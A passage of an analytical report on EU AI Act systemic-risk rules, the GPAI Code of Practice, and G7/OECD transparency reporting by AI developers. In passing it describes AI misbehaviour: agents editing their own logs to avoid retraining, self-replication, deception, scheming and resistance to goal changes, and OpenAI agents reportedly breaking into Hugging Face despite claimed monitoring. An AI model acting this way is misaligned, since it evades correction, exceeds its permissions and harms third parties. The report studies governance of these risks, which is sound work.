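The Act's definition of systemic risk is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, a page on the Act by a nonprofit that works on AI risks. It has three parts:

- The risk is specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
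- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the businesses that build products on the model.

This definition is broader than the one in finance, where one failure sets off others. A model that gave thousands of people usable instructions for a nerve agent could pose a systemic risk without any chain reaction. But the first part of the definition makes it awkward to apply to bias. A small, old model can discriminate as badly as a new one, so a company could argue that bias is not specific to advanced capabilities.

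The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach that number. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as technology improves.

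Neither the G7 Code nor the White House commitments of July 2023 contain a threshold of this kind. Computing power is only a rough measure of danger. The experts who led the drafting of the EU's safety code assumed that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the systemic-risk rules. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, many of them no longer among the most advanced. The threshold was unchanged in the Act as consolidated on 27 July 2026.

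Under Article 55, a company that provides a model with systemic risk has four additional duties:

1. Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use.
3. Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, without undue delay.
4. Protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

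The G7 had asked for much the same in Actions 1, 2, 4 and 6 of its Code, but the duties are now compulsory, including the assessment, which the Code asked for only "as appropriate". Article 55 does not name any item from the G7 list, so someone still had to decide which risks companies should look for.

### What the code of practice kept

That decision came in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies can use the code to show that they meet their duties under the Act.

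The relevant part is the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, as the nonprofit's online edition is called. In its first appendix, the drafters specified four systemic risks, "taking into account international approaches" and recital 110. A signatory must always assess them, as CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out:

- **CBRN.** The model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for malicious actors to obtain.
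- **Loss of control.** People could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or important decision-makers.

The other G7 items did not disappear, but the drafters gave them different roles.

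| G7 item | Place in the EU code of practice |
|---|---|
| Self-replication and training other models | Possible causes of loss of control; self-replication is also on a list of capabilities to consider |
| Tool use and control of physical systems | Capabilities to consider |
| Bias | A tendency to consider; non-discrimination is an example of an area where other risks may arise |
| Privacy | An example of an area where other risks may arise |
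| Disinformation | Partly under harmful manipulation; false content is also an example of another risk |
| Chain reaction | A feature that can make a risk systemic |

A company must consider these other risks, including privacy and bias, and decide which of them its model poses at a systemic level. It must treat the four specified risks as systemic whatever its own view.

Self-replication no longer has a separate entry. The drafters grouped it with deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in a model's goals, where it fits better. The G7 had not listed the other three. The drafters also asked companies to consider a model's "propensities", or tendencies, separately from its capabilities. Propensities would include an agent's tendency to edit its own logs to avoid retraining.

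The code is also much stricter than the G7 text about what a company must do after a bad result. For each specified risk, the company must define measurable levels of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached, and explain which levels it would accept. It must leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall it.

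A company whose model helped biology students plan a dangerous organism could release it under the G7 Code and say it had paid attention to the risk. Under the EU code, it would have to justify the release against risk levels it had written down beforehand, and send that justification to the AI Office before putting the model on the market. The main weakness is that the company still chooses the levels. A regulator can challenge a lenient choice only if it has staff who understand the tests.

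The code is voluntary, like the G7's. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including five of the seven companies that made the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Inflection is not on the list, and Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that Meta declined to sign. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign is still bound by Article 55 and has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

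### Enforcement, and what changed in 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them for new models only on 2 August 2026. For models already on the market when the rules began, enforcement starts a year later, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC).

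The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines (高雅, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

EU lawmakers had amended the Act weeks earlier, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. They did not change recital 110, the threshold or the four duties. Their one change to the chapter on general-purpose models removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a formal legal act. They explained that such codes have "limited legal effect" and do not create a presumption that a signatory complies with the law. Signing the code therefore helps a company argue that it complies, but the Commission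 can still find it in breach.

The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type. Those rules cover many of the everyday harms on the G7 list, including bias. So in late 2026 the Commission can act against a company that neglects CBRN risks in a new frontier model, but the high-risk rules on biased systems are not yet in force.

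The first test came in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

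On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was high time for providers to get their advanced models under control. He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by 24 November the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Commission does not appear to have fined a company or recalled a model yet.

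Staffing is one problem that could limit what the Commission achieves. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people just before the powers took effect. The chairs of the safety chapter had wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. In the 2026 amendments, lawmakers promised the office "adequate resources" but gave no number.

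The other problem is legal. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. If an unreleased model causes an incident during a company's own tests, the company could argue that Article 55 does not yet apply. However, the second duty covers risks from a model's development, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the rules to some models that companies use only internally. A pure research experiment would be a harder case, and some of the most worrying behavior may appear first in such experiments.

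### Was this the list's largest effect?

The G7 can only encourage developers to consider these risks, whereas the Commission can fine them for failing to assess and reduce them. The code of practice also cites recital 110 in its choice of the four compulsory risks, so the recital has had a practical use.

The EU could have written a similar list without the G7, since the White House list and the Bletchley Declaration were both public by early November 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the Act. The missing comma and the phrase "chain reaction" show that the drafters copied the G7 text, but not what they would have written without it.

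The objection is largely right on substance. Without the Code, lawmakers could still have taken chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-replication and bias from the Americans, and loss of control and disinformation from Bletchley. Their list would have lacked nuclear risks, critical infrastructure, models that train other models, and the chain reaction. The four specified risks of 2025 would probably still have been the same, and one of them, loss of control, was never on the G7 list.

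The list was much easier for the EU to adopt from the G7 Code than from the White House commitments. The commitments were an arrangement between one government and seven companies, and European lawmakers might have been reluctant to cite them as an international approach. The EU had helped to negotiate the Code, and the Commission published it on its own website the day the G7 released it, as *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023).

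The Commission may also have influenced the G7 text. Its officials took part in the talks on both texts, so one of them could have written the chain-reaction item for the G7 and later reused it in the EU text. No published drafting history rules this out.

Recital 110 is still probably the list's largest effect so far, because no other use of the G7 wording is tied to duties that a regulator can enforce. But the G7 mostly contributed a ready-made text that the EU had already accepted. The EU added the threshold, the duty to hold back an unacceptable model and the fines, which are the parts that would make a company change its plans.

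## What companies report about these risks

If the G7 risk list changed how companies behave, what they publish about their practices should show some sign of it. The OECD's reporting framework, a questionnaire on the Code of Conduct that opened in February 2025, has 39 questions, none of which mentions CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capability or self-replication. Some large American developers wrote about these risks anyway, but they were mostly describing their own policies.

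### The questionnaire

The OECD tried out a draft in 2024, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) explains. The final version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has seven sections:

1. Identifying and evaluating risks.
2. Managing risks and securing information.
3. Publishing information about advanced AI systems.
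4. Governance and the handling of incidents.
5. Labels and other ways to recognize AI-generated content.
6. Research on safety and on reducing risks to society.
7. Benefits, such as digital education and work toward the UN's development goals.

Companies answer almost every question in their own words and at any length. In the first section, the OECD asks how they define types of risk, "such as unreasonable risks", how they look for misuse, and how they test a model before it leaves development. It also asks whether they use outside experts and how they work with others on "systemic risks". A company that tests its models for knowledge of nerve agents can report this in several of its answers, but a company can also answer every question in full without ever having considered the subject.

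The OECD is more specific about everyday harms. It asks how companies reduce "harmful bias" in training data, how they protect copyright and privacy, and how they support research on disinformation. G7 governments reported these concerns in the summer of 2023. The OECD also asks about cybersecurity, but only about how companies protect their own systems, not about whether their models could be used in cyberattacks.

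The omission may not have been deliberate. The OECD built the questionnaire around the Code's eleven actions. If it wrote the questions action by action, it would have come across bias in four of them and self-replication in only one.

### Who checks the answers

According to the FAQ in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OECD staff verify that an organization comes from an eligible jurisdiction, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but they do not assess the substance of its answers. The organization itself attests that the answers are accurate, and the OECD publishes them in full.

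Organizations that report may appear under the "HAIP Brand", a public list of participants. The OECD warns that being listed does not certify compliance with the Code. It can ask for supporting documents, and it can remove organizations that give false information, act inconsistently with their reports or go more than a year without a new one. But its staff do not assess the substance of reports, so they are unlikely to discover a false answer unless someone such as a journalist, competitor or employee points it out.

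### The OECD's study of the first 20 reports

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?*, published in September 2025, compares what organizations wrote about each part of the questionnaire in the first 20 submissions. Five more reports, including Amazon's, arrived between October and December, too late for the study.

*G7 AI transparency reporting*, the OECD's summary of the findings, reports that larger technology firms tended to concentrate on systemic risks and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Developers of highly capable models had set capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. "A small number" of organizations were looking into security problems related to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

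Companies with consumer products often published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts. Contracts are a poor way to disclose severe risks. If a hospital buys a model that can explain how to grow pathogens, it may learn this from the contract, but people outside the hospital would also be at risk and would not see the contract.

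The summary does not give the number of organizations that mention CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capability or self-replication, so it does not show how widely companies addressed the severe risks on the list. The analysts could have counted these mentions, but the result would have been hard to interpret. A company might omit biological weapons because it found the risk negligible, never looked into it, or was not asked about it.

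The reports were also hard to compare. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, attributes their wide variation partly to the unstructured questionnaire. The OECD had defined "advanced AI" so broadly that participants ranged from frontier developers to small teams working on regional language models. Participants strongly objected to ranking the reports because a ranking could penalize companies for being honest. This concern is reasonable, since a company that admits a weakness could rank below one that answers vaguely. But without some comparison, a government cannot use the reports to tell which developers handle weapons risks well.

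The OECD (2025) nevertheless opened its press release by saying that leading developers were "taking significant steps" to make their systems more robust and secure. The study supports only the narrower claim that the developers reported taking such steps.

### Six reports compared

In April 2025, four American developers (Anthropic, 2025; Google, 2025; Microsoft, 2025; OpenAI, 2025) and two Japanese companies (NTT, 2025; Fujitsu, 2025) each filed a report titled *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report*. The table compares their answers on identifying and evaluating risks and includes some details from later answers.

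| Company | CBRN misuse | Offensive cyber capability | Self-replication or control | Bias | Disinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not named | Not named | Not named | Refers readers to results elsewhere | Not named |
| Google | Not named, but has thresholds for "misuse" | Tests for it | Tests for "self-proliferation"; has thresholds for deceptive alignment | General commitment; research on training data | Tests for persuasion |
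| Microsoft | Tracks help with all four kinds of weapon | Tracks it, including attacks on critical infrastructure | Tracks "advanced autonomy" | Measures content related to hate and unfairness | Measures election-related content |
| OpenAI | Tests for chemical and biological risks | Tests for it | Tests for autonomy; outsiders test for scheming | Covers performance across groups of users | Covers misleading content and influence operations |
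| NTT | Not named | Only defense against attacks | Not named | Checks whether gender, age or race changes the output | Not named, but studies false answers |
| Fujitsu | Not named | Only weaknesses in AI systems | Not named | A main focus | Not named |

In these answers, two of the six companies name CBRN weapons or a subset of them, three name offensive cyber capability, and only Google names something close to self-replication. These six reports are too few to represent all 25, especially since four come from frontier model developers, who have the most reason to discuss such risks.

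Microsoft comes closest to the G7 list. It tracks whether a model gives "significant capability uplift" to someone trying to build a weapon or carry out a destructive cyberattack. The third ability it tracks, advanced autonomy, includes doing AI research, which overlaps with the G7's item on models that train other models. Microsoft also goes beyond what the G7 asked for by promising to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently reduce.

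OpenAI similarly requires safeguards before it deploys a model that scores "High" on capability, and before it further develops one that scores "Critical". It had outside groups test its o1 model for autonomy and for scheming (pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate). Google sets thresholds for deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's goals. Both companies therefore reported on forms of loss of control, although the Code omits the subject.

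Anthropic does not neglect these risks, but its report is the least informative of the six because most of its answers refer readers to sections of its Transparency Hub, a website about its safety practices. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the lengths of 24 reports. Anthropic's has 10 pages, Microsoft's has 60, and that of MGOIT, a very small Romanian company, has 22. The length of a report is therefore a poor guide to how much testing a company does.

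The Japanese companies mostly describe the problems of ordinary business software. NTT sorts uses of AI into three levels of risk and checks for false answers, bias and misuse of personal data. Fujitsu has a scanner that looks for more than 7,700 known vulnerabilities in generative AI, and software for detecting unfair results. These priorities may be sensible. NTT wrote that it was not further training the foundation models it used, and it was researching very light models for Japanese text, which are less likely than a frontier model to help with a weapon. But neither company explained in these answers why it had left out the severe risks, so a reader cannot tell whether it had considered them.

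### Did the companies respond to the list?

The reports contain little sign that the G7 Code prompted the companies' work on severe risks. When OpenAI, Google and Microsoft describe these risks, they cite their own frameworks. Some of the work is older than the Code. In early 2023, ARC tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself, and the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dates the first version of that policy to 19 September 2023, six weeks before the G7 published the Code.

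The companies' answers also differ from the G7 list in ways that suggest they did not work through it. Google and OpenAI discuss deception and scheming, which are not on the list. None of the six companies mentions a chain reaction affecting a city when explaining how it defines risks, although the G7 gave that risk its own item.

NTT reports that it aligns its risk definitions with the Code, the EU AI Act and Japanese guidelines. However, its report includes none of the frontier items, so it apparently did not draw on the severe part of the Code's list. Anthropic cites the Code among the commitments related to its practices, but this does not show that the Code prompted them.

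Companies also gave very different answers about the vague term "systemic risks". OpenAI began with child protection and election integrity, and mentioned CBRN risks only in its third point. Google listed its work with industry groups. Fujitsu described its quality control, and NTT wrote that it would call in risk managers and lawyers if it found such a risk. The OECD had repeated the G7's term without defining it, so readers cannot tell from these answers which company takes severe risks most seriously.

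The questionnaire may still have had a weaker effect if employees completing it discovered that nobody was responsible for testing a model for dangerous abilities. Several participants told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams. But a questionnaire that never mentioned weapons or self-replication would do little to focus these improvements on those risks.

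### Who reported in 2026, and who did not

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) describes it as simpler, especially for small and medium-sized companies, with separate questions for companies that develop models, build applications or only use AI. It also covers AI agents. Companies should therefore face fewer irrelevant questions, but the announcement does not mention questions about weapons, cyberattacks or self-replication.

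By late November the OECD had published 35 reports from 2026, ten more than in the previous year. They include new ones from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. One American entry has no name, like the entry for Google's 2025 report, so Google probably filed again too. The OECD plans to analyze the submissions it received by 1 September.

Much of the growth came from organizations that are unlikely to create catastrophic risks. Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris. A preparatory school in South Korea reported in both years. Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models, is probably the most relevant newcomer. No British or Italian organization reported in either year, although both countries helped to write the Code.

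Some major developers are missing:

- Meta and Inflection, two of the seven companies that made the White House commitments, have never reported.
- Neither has xAI.
- Amazon reported in October 2025, but not in 2026.
- Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, pledged in May 2026 to use the new version but had not reported by late November.

Amazon had made the same pledge. In all, nine first-year organizations had not reported again by late November, although five of them had pledged to.

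Chinese companies are also absent. They may be ineligible, since Observatorio Global UDLAP describes participants as coming from "OECD and related countries". Their absence leaves a serious gap in reporting on self-replication, because researchers used Chinese open-weight models in the main experiments of 2026.

A company that is not on the OECD's list may still publish its own safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes Meta and xAI among nine companies whose policies set capability thresholds. Meta has also joined an agreement to share information on CBRN and advanced cyber threats with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs that arrangement, so Meta may share a warning with its competitors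 without reporting it to the OECD.

### What the reports add to other disclosures

Frontier developers' reports add little about severe risks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's framework as covering CBRN and cyber misuse, harmful manipulation, AI research and misalignment. Google's answer to the OECD was less clear, referring only to thresholds for misuse and deceptive alignment. OpenAI's framework separates chemical and biological risks, which the company tracks, from nuclear and radiological risks, which it is still studying, but its G7 report does not make this distinction.

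The difference is clearest with Anthropic. Its G7 report named neither CBRN weapons nor AI that does research by itself, but the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) describes the company's thresholds for both. By July 2026, Anthropic's policy also provided for public risk reports and external reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* considers the risk reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what the company chooses to report.

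New laws have further reduced the value of the G7 reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act will require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Under the G7 framework, a company that reports once a year can mention an incident many months after it happens. In the EU, providers of the most capable models must assess systemic risks and report serious incidents whether or not they file a report with the OECD.

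Starting in 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could compare a company's claims with its internal records, which OECD staff do not do.

The G7 reports add more about other organizations. A Japanese telecommunications company or a Romanian firm with a handful of employees is unlikely to publish a frontier safety framework, and most state laws on frontier AI would not apply to it. The OECD lets such organizations describe their practices publicly. This can be useful for bias and privacy, but it matters less for mass-casualty risks because these organizations rarely build the models that pose them.

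### The argument over voluntary reporting

Supporters can point out that a common questionnaire makes companies easier to compare. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework (HAIP)* (2025) describes comparability as part of the framework's purpose. A bank in a country without an AI law could ask two suppliers the same questions about how they test their products, which would be much easier than searching two websites with different headings. Small companies also get a template they can complete without a large legal department.

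The argument is strongest for governments that cannot yet write or enforce detailed rules. They can see what companies elsewhere do and ask local companies to explain any difference. Voluntary practice may also become law. AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports* reports Anthropic's view that the principles behind voluntary frameworks contributed to SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice. However, this supports the companies' own safety frameworks, not specifically reports to the OECD.

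Comparison has been difficult even among the best-known companies. A reader comparing how Microsoft and Anthropic handle biological risks will find a description of a tracked ability in one report and directions to a website in the other. The OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* reports that participating companies were also unsure how much to disclose. Some caution is justified for weapons tests, because a detailed answer could help an attacker.

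The lack of verification is a more serious problem than the uneven detail. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it monitored advanced AI agents in real time with systems that "track and enforce safe behavior". Fifteen months later, about 700 of its agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. A customer who relied on OpenAI's answer would have had no independent evidence of how well the monitoring worked. The answer may still have been true when OpenAI gave it, since monitoring can fail and the company may have changed its practices before the attack.

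Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that Google had released the model without the expected safety document. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington nonprofit, complained that some major labs' safety reports were not keeping up with their releases, despite earlier pledges, including to the G7. Google filed its OECD report nine days after the article appeared. A weak test for biological risks is harder for outsiders to notice than a missing document.

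The framework also does not set a level of risk at which a company should stop. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft set their own thresholds. A developer with no threshold can participate on the same terms, and one that prefers not to answer can stay out, as Meta and xAI have done. Participation is therefore a weak signal of safety, and a government that relied on the reports would know little about some of the companies it had most reason to question.

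The OECD could make the reports more useful without new legal powers. For each severe risk on the G7 list, it could ask whether the company has tested its most capable model for that risk, who ran the test, and where the public can read the result. A company that considers a risk irrelevant could explain why, as NTT might by saying in one sentence that its models are too limited to help with weapons. Anthropic could still link to its own website, but readers would know which risk the link was about. The answers would still be unverified, but readers could see which questions a company had not answered.
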